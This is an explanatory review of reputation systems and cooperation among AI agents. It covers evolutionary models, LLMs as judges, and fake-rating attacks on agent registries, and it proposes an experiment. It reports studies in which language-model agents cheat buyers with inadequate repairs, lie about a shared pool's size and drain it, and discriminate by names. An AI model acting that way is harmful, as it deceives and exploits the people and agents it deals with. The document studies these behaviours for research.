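Suppose every agent uses stern judging but forms its own opinion of the others. The bank's agent thinks the firm's agent is bad and refuses to help it. Observers who agree approve of the refusal. Observers who think the firm's agent is good now think the bank's agent is bad, so they refuse to help it. Anyone who still thinks well of the bank's agent then disapproves of those observers. A single mistaken opinion can set off a chain of refusals, each of which looks justified to some observers and selfish to others. This is the punishment dilemma, in which agents have to refuse to help defectors in order to deter them, but risk their own reputations when they do.

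Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, modeled a donation game among 100 agents. Each agent can always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate only with those it considers good. Agents meet at random and copy strategies that earn more. They make errors 1% of the time, both when they act and when they assess each other. When each agent forms its own private opinions of the others, cooperation is close to zero under every rule for judging reputations except image scoring, even when the benefit is several times the cost. Under stern judging, cooperators and defectors are both about as likely to have a good reputation as a bad one, so agents can't selectively refuse to help defectors. Image scoring does better because it judges donors without considering the recipient's reputation, so disagreements don't spread. But it penalizes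 agents for refusing to help defectors, and cooperation stays below 65%.

As a remedy, Pires and Santos add an artificial agent that always cooperates with those it considers good and refuses the rest. It may have many copies, but they all share one opinion of each agent. The other agents, which stand in for humans, judge it only by whether it helps, because people seem to judge machines more by their actions and humans more by their intentions.

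Cooperation rises under image scoring and simple standing even if agents meet the artificial agent only occasionally. Under shunning and stern judging, cooperation barely changes until they meet it more often, and then jumps to nearly 100%. The artificial agent rewards cooperators directly and also widens the gap between the reputations of cooperators and defectors. It has to be selective, because helping everyone lowers cooperation under image scoring and simple standing.

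More agreement isn't always better, however. Under shunning, observers disagree more as cooperation rises, because they had previously agreed that almost everyone was bad. Most agents eventually help everyone and leave it to the artificial agent to refuse defectors, which is convenient but makes cooperation depend on a single judge whose mistakes affect everyone who deals with it. In a market of unequal agents, only a powerful agent or the platform would have the resources to play this role, and a powerful agent might use it to lower its competitors' reputations.

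Disagreement about a person's reputation can also depend on that person's wealth. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* compared ratings and behavior in several communities. In two of them, people whom many neighbors called generous were often called selfish by many others. In a third, neighbors were more likely to punish those with a reputation for generosity, perhaps because some wealthy people seemed generous to one group and selfish to another. According to the study, the poorest people probably seem selfish because they have too little to give. The study warns against relying on fully averaged reputations. A log could instead show how far ratings differ, or let the small trader's agent see only the ratings from other small agents.

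### Language models as judges

Agents can disagree about what a public log shows if each uses its own language model to interpret the entries. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. They also gave the models the second person's reputation and asked whether the first person was good or bad.

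Nearly all the models judged helping a good recipient to be good and refusing one to be bad, but their judgments varied more when the recipient was bad. Most still approved of helping but differed on whether refusing was acceptable, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned toward shunning. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may judge differently, but models from one family also differed from each other. If the firm's agent and the small trader's agent used different models, or different versions of the same one, they could disagree about whom to trust based on the same log.

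Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everyone uses the same rule. With public reputations and a benefit of five times the cost, about 96% of acts are cooperative under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. The order changes when reputations are private. Llama 3.3 70B's rule produces the most cooperation with public reputations but almost none with private ones, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produces a moderate amount.

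Shunning and stern judging are especially hard on an agent that gets a bad reputation because it has little to give. Under both rules, any agent that helps a partner with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too. If the small trader's agent is rated badly because it gives small amounts, even a partner that knows the rating is undeserved has a reason not to help it.

Pires and colleagues also tried to change how a few of the models judge. Telling them that their ratings could affect others' choices, and that the goal was to maximize cooperation, moved all of them toward image scoring. Asking them to imagine themselves in the helper's place moved some toward shunning and others toward simple standing. A marketplace would probably do better to give every judge the same explicit rule. Stern judging would suit a marketplace where each agent has a single shared reputation, and image scoring would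 suit one where agents form their own opinions.

### Choosing by group markers

Even an accurate record doesn't help if agents choose partners by something else. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained reinforcement learners in a game where six players pair up to row across a river for apples. The boat moves fastest if both partners row properly, and an agent loses points if it rows properly but its partner doesn't. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a cooperative partner does best by cooperating too, so it mainly needs to find the right partner.

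Each learner trained with 20 programmed players, half of which cooperated. Players were purple or teal, and the researchers varied how closely color matched behavior. Each player also had a badge, so a learner could recognize individuals and remember how they had rowed. The researchers then tested the learners with new players whose color was unrelated to their behavior.

Learners from strongly biased populations continued to choose partners by color. The stronger the bias in training, the more they discriminated, and none of them reliably learned to ignore color. Memory reduced discrimination somewhat. On an index that is positive when agents choose more by color than by behavior, the average for learners with memory fell from 6.8 in the first of eight races to 4.6 in the last, while the average for learners without memory rose from 8.7 to 13.2. When there were only two races, learners discriminated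 more, with or without memory.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also calculated how much this habit would lower an agent's score in a simplified version of the game. If half of the potential partners cooperate, an agent that always picks by color and never leaves a partner can expect 12 points over eight rounds. An agent that observes everyone's behavior after the first round can expect 22.5, and a perfectly informed one 24. The learners could have observed everyone, but they played much more like the first agent.

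A similar bias later turned up in language models. In the 2025 study by Pires and colleagues, nearly all the models' ratings varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, although the context of the interaction mattered more. In an agent market, the marker could be a small computing budget or an unfamiliar owner. If most of the small agents that the bank's agent met in training were unreliable, it might turn down the small trader's agent whatever the log contained. Based on the 2021 results, training agents in less biased populations and giving them more opportunities to judge individuals might reduce this bias.

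### New identities and false ratings

An agent with a bad record may also be able to discard it. Such (2013) notes in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* that reputation models assume long-lived identities, but a cheat can adopt a new identity and start again.

This limits how much shunning can deter. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a defection gains 1 unit and each round of shunning costs 2. Suppose a new identity costs F units and other agents defect against any newcomer for m rounds. A cheat that gets caught can then limit its loss to F + 2m, however long others would have shunned its old identity. If the chance of being seen is q, cheating is worthwhile unless

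q(F + 2m) > 1.

If others see one defection in ten, F + 2m must be more than 10, where F is the entry fee and m is the number of probation rounds. If identities are free, every newcomer, honest or not, would need more than five rounds of probation. An entry fee of just over 10 units would also work, but the small trader's agent, with 5 units, couldn't pay it, while the firm's agent, with 100, would hardly notice it.

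A cheat can also use extra identities to rate itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this in ERC-8004, a standard for public registries in which AI agents have identities and clients can rate them. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator controls. In the registries' first months, January to May 2026, owners registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains, but only 3% to 15% of the agents on each blockchain had a valid registration file listing a working service.

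Anyone except its owner can rate an agent, even without having used it. The owner can therefore rate the agent from a new account. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged groups of accounts that shared a first funder.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
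| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A platform might fund its users' accounts, so a common source of money doesn't prove common control, and the flagged shares may be too high. But payment records also suggest that many ratings are fake, since only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made any payment of the kind that agents there use to buy services. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

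Manipulation is so cheap partly because the registry's own summary is a plain average of numbers with almost no upper or lower limit. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 helps less than one might expect. To raise an average of m over n ratings to a target t, a cheat then needs

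n(t − m)/(100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. An agent with 400 such ratings needs 400, but on Base these would cost only about $1.08.

The average can also mix amounts with judgments, because reviewers used the same field for star ratings, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. An agent that averaged everything would treat a provider's large revenue as a sign of good conduct.

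Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a median instead of an average, because a cheat would then have to corrupt about half of the ratings. They also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task. That would stop the cheapest attacks, but an owner could still use one account to pay another and get most of the money back. They also suggest giving ratings more weight when the reviewer has spent more. This would make fakes more expensive, but it would also give the firm's agent more influence over the small trader's reputation than the trader's agent would have over the firm's.

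Another approach is to start from buyers that an agent already has reason to trust. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings from 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. It treats payments as links between buyers and providers, and rates a provider by its connections to the buyer's trusted network. One version measures how much could flow along these links from the buyer to the provider. Payments between fake accounts don't raise the rating unless those accounts also gain links to the trusted network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payment authorization, so creating more fake identities doesn't increase how much honest agents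 extend to the group behind them.

However, these ratings differ from one buyer to the next. Two agents with different trusted networks may disagree about the same provider, which can bring back the punishment dilemma if they also judge each other by whom they refuse. A small provider that is new to the market may also have no links to anyone's trusted network, so it would look much like a fake even if it did excellent work.

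### Reporting a powerful partner

Partners may also withhold honest ratings because they are afraid of retaliation. For example, the firm's agent and the small trader's agent create 10 units a month together, but the firm's agent could earn 6 elsewhere and the small trader's agent only 1. If they split the 10 units 6 to 4, the firm's agent can punish a bad rating by ending the partnership without losing anything, while the small trader's agent would lose 3 of its 4 units. The small trader's agent would bear the whole loss from reporting mistreatment, and the agents it warns would get most of the benefit.

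The firm's agent could also retaliate with a bad rating. If the small trader's agent has four ratings of 100, a zero lowers its average to 80, but if the firm's agent has 400 ratings of 100, a zero lowers its average only to 99.75. Honest agents may therefore hold back criticism of large partners even when both sides have the same right to rate each other.

A powerful agent might also pressure a client into withdrawing a bad rating. ERC-8004 lets clients revoke their own ratings. The registry keeps a revoked rating on record but leaves it out of the average, so the agent's score could recover. Showing the number of withdrawn ratings next to the average would make this easier to notice.

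A platform could prevent retaliatory ratings by publishing both sides' ratings at the same time, once neither side can change them. The firm's agent could still end the partnership after reading what the small trader's agent wrote. Anonymous ratings would help only if the firm's agent had enough partners that it couldn't guess who had complained. If the log instead recorded every missed check automatically, the small trader's agent wouldn't have to choose between keeping quiet and losing its partner.

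## What language-model agents do with reputation, choice and power

A log that records every missed check protects the small trader's agent only if other agents read it and act on it. Experiments with language models have begun to test whether they do. Most give agents either a public record or a choice of partner, and the main experiment on unequal power does not let weaker agents leave. Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact rates of cooperation may not hold for current agents.

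### Records without a choice of partner

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model was told to maximize its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. If both name $5, either could earn more by undercutting to $4, and the same incentive pushes prices down until both earn $2.

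Only GPT-4o often cooperated in a single round, about half the time in three of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time:

- With repetition, the same players stayed together, with an 80% chance of another round.
- With reputation, players met random new partners each round and saw what had happened in each partner's last three rounds. A longer version also covered the partner's former partners, their partners, and so on.
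- With mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party whose plan was public.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, longer record | Mediation | Contracts |
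|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Reputation did worse than repetition in every game, and in the traveler's dilemma it did no better than having no mechanism. Weak incentives don't explain this. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 point, and each later round of mutual defection yields 1 point less than mutual cooperation. If partners punish a defection for the three rounds in which they can see it, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points, so a model that expected others to use the records should have cooperated.

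The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time when a partner had defected in the previous round. But a good record did little to increase cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, though some of this difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation after the first round, the only one in which nobody has a record.

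Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models found histories hard to interpret. An agent has to infer from a history what its partner will do next, whereas a contract states how payoffs will change. In the reputation conditions, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than with any other mechanism. The models also had no agreed assessment rule, so one could see a defection as justified punishment while another saw it as a reason to retaliate.

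The longer record should have helped with that problem by showing whom a partner had defected against. But an observer may have to trace a chain of defections back to its start to tell punishment from exploitation. The proof by Tewolde and colleagues that this kind of punishment can sustain cooperation assumes a complete history, whereas the models saw only three rounds, too few to make the longer record useful. In further Prisoner's Dilemma tests with reputation, the models cooperated more when histories were shorter. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which should have reduced cooperation.

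The models used reputation better when nobody had a reason to exploit a cooperator. In the stag hunt, where players do best by cooperating if they expect their partner to cooperate, the models averaged 4.96 points with reputation, 4.79 with repetition and 4.33 with contracts, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism.

### What contracts and mediators add

Contracts can remove the temptation to defect. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2. Each player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

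A mediator can have much the same effect by cooperating on everyone's behalf if all players delegate to it, and defecting on behalf of those who delegated if anyone does not. The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use, so one good proposal could be enough for the whole group. Mediation scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even after the group had chosen a mediator.

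Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if models that earned more became more common. The average score rose to 0.99 with repetition and about 1 with mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation because the reputation results came from mixed groups whose partners kept changing. CoopEval therefore doesn't show whether competition between models would also raise scores under reputation.

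Contracts raised total earnings the most but left large gaps between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. With the shorter reputation record, the averages ranged only from 0.20 to 0.40. The models had equal resources and took the same roles, so these gaps come from how they played. If the firm's agent also had a better outside option, it might get a more one-sided contract from the small trader's agent. Tewolde lists the exploitation of weaker agents among the questions still under study and stresses that CoopEval compares particular versions of each mechanism.

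### Keeping good partners and dropping bad ones

CoopEval's agents could respond to a bad record only by defecting. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, also let agents decide whom to stay connected to. Their system, RepuNet, had 20 GPT-4o mini agents, ten described in their prompts as self-interested and ten as altruistic. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short opinion of its partner, scored the partner from −1 to 1, and decided whether to keep or cut their link. It could also gossip about the partner to another agent, which judged how credible the gossip was.

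Ren and colleagues tested the system in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in a voluntary program to save electricity, and in an investment game where the agent receiving the money could break its promise to share the returns. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Saving electricity | Investment |
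|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the self-interested agents must have changed their behavior for average cooperation to reach 93%. If the ten altruistic agents always cooperated and everyone played equally often, the ten self-interested agents would have had to cooperate 86% of the time. They could have changed less if defectors played fewer games because others had dropped them. Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results, with 95% cooperation in the full system and 10% and 25%, respectively, without it.

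The contrast with CoopEval is large, but so are the differences in design:

| | CoopEval, reputation | RepuNet |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Random new ones each round | Agents can keep or cut links |
| Response to a defector | Defect | Defect, cut the link or gossip |
| Record | Moves from the last three rounds | A written opinion and a score, updated after each meeting |
| Instructions | Every agent maximizes its own points | Half are self-interested and half altruistic |

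In theory, partner choice is the most important difference, because it lets an agent protect itself without adding a defection to its own record. But Ren and colleagues had no condition in which agents kept their reputations but met partners at random, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect came from partner choice. The agents also wrote down how others probably saw them, which may have encouraged them to behave well whether or not anyone would drop them.

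Gossip added only three percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, less than the usual variation between runs. Agents without gossip knew only how partners had treated them, so most of RepuNet's success didn't depend on information from third parties. Agents in a group of 20 can learn a lot from their own meetings, but a public log would probably matter more in a large market, where the small trader's agent rarely meets anyone twice.

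Gossip was also a poor way to warn others, since about 90% of it in the electricity scenario was positive. If agents in a market shared mostly praise, complaints about the firm's agent might not spread widely, even if the small trader's agent risked making them.

By the end of the runs, cooperative agents had formed dense clusters and agents with low scores had few links. Every agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma could offer its partner the same benefit, so a low score mostly reflected bad conduct. If agents also gave low scores to partners with little to offer, the same process could isolate the small trader's agent.

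### Choosing without a public record

Agents that don't know how potential partners have behaved in the past have to choose between them using other information. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose one of six agents to help with a task. They told the model that the candidates had the same ability, tools, speed and cost, and gave it a short description of each candidate's personality.

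In 150 trials, the language-model agent chose the organized, disciplined candidate 103 times, the imaginative one 33 times and the one quick to notice risks 14 times. It never chose the other three. The imaginative candidate got every creative task, and the organized one got 97% of planning tasks and 97% of problem-solving tasks. The candidates were supposed to be equally capable, so small differences in wording decided nearly all the choices.

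In another 225 trials, Wang and colleagues also gave the choosing agent one of the personalities. It picked a candidate like itself in 11% of trials, less than the 17% expected by chance and the opposite of sorting by similarity. Organized choosers picked the organized candidate 29% of the time, compared with 69% for choosers with no assigned personality, and often explained that they wanted someone who would add what they lacked. Across all 375 trials, no chooser picked the candidate described as "very warm, cooperative, and accommodating."

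That doesn't mean the model dislikes cooperative partners, because the same description warned that the candidate was reluctant to disagree, which could be a real drawback. The chooser also would lose nothing if its partner behaved badly, and a description isn't evidence of past conduct. More generally, copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If people disagree about what makes a good partner, more candidates can find someone who wants them.

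Any number of choosers could also pick the same popular candidate. In the experiment by Stallen and colleagues, a rich, productive player could have only one partner at a time, so the others still had someone to play with. An AI agent that can run a copy for every customer might leave weaker agents with no partners at all.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), trade became concentrated in a market of four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be minor or serious, but only the seller can tell which. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only a minor problem, while a full repair costs 6 and fixes either kind. The buyer pays whether or not the repair works, but gains 10 only if it does. In each of 16 rounds, buyers see the prices and either pick a seller or stay out and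 receive 1.6.

Erlei and Meub made sellers anonymous in some markets and gave them fixed names in others. They call the second condition reputation, but each buyer knew only how a seller had treated them personally. The table compares GPT-5.1 under different instructions with people in an earlier experiment. Each cell gives the result for anonymous sellers first, then for sellers with fixed names.

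| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, sellers maximize own payoff | GPT-5.1, sellers care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problems given the cheap repair | 73% / 64% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 5% |
| Buyers per active seller | 1.5 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.2 / 2.7 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Buyer's earnings per round | 1.2 / 0.9 | 1.6 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 0.9 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

The goal that sellers were given affected their honesty far more than whether buyers could recognize them. Fixed names raised buyers' earnings when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered them when sellers were told to maximize their own payoff. In the second case, buyers earned less than they would have by staying out of the market.

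The buyers gave too much weight to price. A seller that charges 4 and always does the cheap repair leaves the buyer with an average of 1, because the repair works only half the time. A seller that charges 7 and always does the full repair leaves the buyer with 3 and still earns 1. A buyer that looks only at price picks the first seller and ends up worse off on average. Reputation would have done little to help even a more careful buyer when nearly every seller was cheating, because the buyer had no honest seller to switch to.

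Everyone also knew that the market would close after 16 rounds. Selfish sellers should cheat in the last round, when they have no future customers to lose. If buyers expect this no matter how sellers behaved earlier, a good reputation is worth nothing in round 15 either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The small effect of reputation is therefore about what game theory predicts, and it may not apply to a market with a public log and no fixed end.

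The sellers had equal costs, but the results suggest how unequal resources might matter. Sellers told to maximize the combined payoff of buyer and seller set such low prices that they lost about 1 unit per round on average. The firm's agent could sustain such losses long after the small trader's agent had run out of money, which would happen soon. If buyers choose mainly by price, the firm's agent could gain customers by selling at a loss, whatever its record.

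Language models can also differ from people in ways that averages don't show. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models play a networked Prisoner's Dilemma that people had played earlier. Players couldn't choose their neighbors. Llama 4 came closest to the human results. On a regular grid, its agents cooperated 29% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people, and cooperation fell early on in both groups before leveling off. But individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 among people.

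That gap matters for partner choice because, in Russell and colleagues' model of learning agents, the incentive to cooperate grows with the variance in how often agents cooperate. Here, that variance was about six times as large among people as among language-model agents. A market full of copies of one model might therefore give agents less reason to use a reputation record than a group of people would.

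### A ruler that nobody can leave

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested agents that had unequal power but could not choose their partners. In the simulation, called SovSim, four copies of the same model share a pool for up to 12 rounds. The pool starts at $120, and each agent can take up to $30 per round in multiples of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost.

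Each agent's payoff in a round is

(amount taken)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4.

An agent that takes $3 gains 1 unit directly but loses 0.75 because the pool shrinks, for a net gain of 0.25. The other three agents lose 0.75 each. To sustain a full pool, the group can take at most $60 per round, or $15 each.

Borah ran the game in four versions. In the first, everyone chooses at once. In the second, three workers choose first, and a boss with the same $30 limit chooses after seeing what they took. The third replaces the boss with a king, who can take everything that remains. In the fourth, only the king knows the true size of the pool, and he can lie about it before the others choose. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

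| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models Borah tested, survival was 35% lower with a boss than with equal power, 73% lower with a king, and 87% lower with a king who could lie.

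GPT-4o and GPT-5 both preserved the pool under a boss, but only GPT-4o did so under a king. GPT-4o's king took an average of 30% of what the others had left, and the group earned a total of 953 units. GPT-5's king took 38%, the pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds, and the group earned 185 units. Under a king, the pool survived in all five GPT-4o runs and in none of the GPT-5 runs, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. However, Borah used a setting that makes a model's answers less random, so the five runs may provide less evidence than five independent runs would.

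GPT-5's habits in the equal version may have left less room for error. Its agents took the full $60 the pool could sustain, while GPT-4o's took about $49. If three peasants each take $15, a king can take only $15 without shrinking the pool, compared with $24 if they each take $12. Newer models were not always worse, since Gemini 3.1 Flash also preserved the pool in every run with an ordinary king.

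Even a selfish king would earn less by emptying the pool early. Suppose the peasants take $15 each and leave $75. A king that takes all of it earns 25 units and effectively ends the game, while a king that takes $15 earns 20 units every round, or 240 over the whole game. The most profitable plan is to take $15 each round until the last and then take everything, for a total of 245. In the surviving runs that Borah plotted for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little at first and a large share at the end.

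The other models seem able to recognise this in principle. In a separate test, all six models in the table chose the strategy that yielded more over several rounds at least 92% of the time. Yet when GPT-4o mini played the king, it destroyed the pool after one round. SovSim is therefore better evidence that language models handle unchecked power badly than that they exploit others for profit.

The weaker agents could respond only by changing how much they took themselves. A summary of earlier rounds showed them how the king had behaved, but they couldn't leave, choose another king, punish the one they had or talk to each other. If all three took the maximum of $30, only $30 would remain for the king, and the pool would shrink to $60 even if the king took nothing.

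Letting the peasants leave would not necessarily restrain the king. The pool doubles with or without them, so if they left, the king would have all of it. Like the firm's agent with its own computing budget, the king would lose little if others avoided it. To test whether avoidance restrains the king, a new version of SovSim would have to make the pool's growth depend on the weaker agents and let them move to another pool.

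### The missing experiment

As Borah points out, earlier simulations of shared resources with language models gave every agent the same powers. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given language-model agents a public record, a choice of partners and unequal resources together. Anthropic's Project Deal had free choice and unequal negotiators, but no record of past conduct. Researchers have tested the parts separately, so it is still unclear whether a good record would help a weak agent find worthwhile partners.

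An experiment could answer this with the two-player public goods game that Stallen and colleagues used with people. Eight agents would play in pairs, with contributions multiplied by 1.5 and each pair splitting its pot equally. In equal groups, everyone would have 50 units per round. In unequal groups, four agents would have 75 units and four would have 25, so the total would be the same. Each kind of group would play under four conditions:

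| | No public record | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners | Agents know only their own past games | Agents can respond to a record only by giving less |
| Chosen partners | Agents choose by wealth and their own experience | Agents choose by wealth and conduct |

A partnership would need both agents' consent, and an agent without a partner would keep its units. The record would list the amount and the share that each agent gave, separately for rich and poor partners. The game would have a 95% chance of continuing after each round, so no agent could plan for the last round. The researchers would instruct every agent to maximize its own earnings. They would mix several models in each group and rotate them between rich and poor positions, so that a model's skill wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of wealth.

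The design also needs groups in which everyone has 25 units and groups in which everyone has 75, because otherwise an effect of large or small stakes could be mistaken for an effect of inequality. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large still cooperated at different rates depending on the size of the payoffs.

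This game would be a hard test for the poor agents. The table shows how much each agent gains in a round compared with keeping its units.

| Pair | Contributions | Rich agent gains | Poor agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rich agents | 75 and 75 | 37.5 each | – |
| Two poor agents | 25 and 25 | – | 12.5 each |
| Rich and poor | 75 and 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Rich and poor | 25 and 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Rich and poor | 0 and 25 | 18.75 | −6.25 |

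A rich agent gains nothing from a poor partner if both give everything, so it has no reason to accept those terms. If both give 25 units, each gains 12.5, which is as much as the poor agent could get from a cooperative poor partner. The record might therefore help poor agents mainly by letting them avoid exploiters and find each other.

The main measure would be the poor agents' average gain, counting a round without a partner as zero. Call it G₀ with random partners and no record, Gᵣ with only the record, G𝒸 with only partner choice, and G with both. The record is worth more when agents can choose their partners if

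(G − G𝒸) − (Gᵣ − G₀) > 0.

Suppose poor agents gain 4 units per round with random partners and no reputation record, 6 with only the record, 3 with only partner choice, and 10 with both. The record then adds 7 units when agents can choose partners (10 − 3) and 2 when they can't (6 − 4). The difference is 5, so the record helps poor agents more when they can choose partners. If they gained only 4 with both, the difference would be −1, and they would be no better off than with neither.

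Averages can't show whether an agent benefits from its own conduct, because cooperative agents may differ from others in other ways too. The researchers could therefore add agents with fixed scripts. One poor agent would always give everything and another would always give nothing. Two rich agents would both give everything to rich partners, but one would match a poor partner's 25 units and the other would give poor partners nothing.

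The mechanism would fail for weak agents if the generous poor agent earned no more than the selfish one, and it would fail to restrain strong agents if the rich agent that exploited poor partners earned at least as much as the fair one. Either result would be the strongest evidence against the mechanism if agents in the equal groups had kept cooperating with the same record and the same freedom to choose partners. If cooperation collapsed in those groups too, the more likely explanation would be that the models couldn't use the record well, as in CoopEval.
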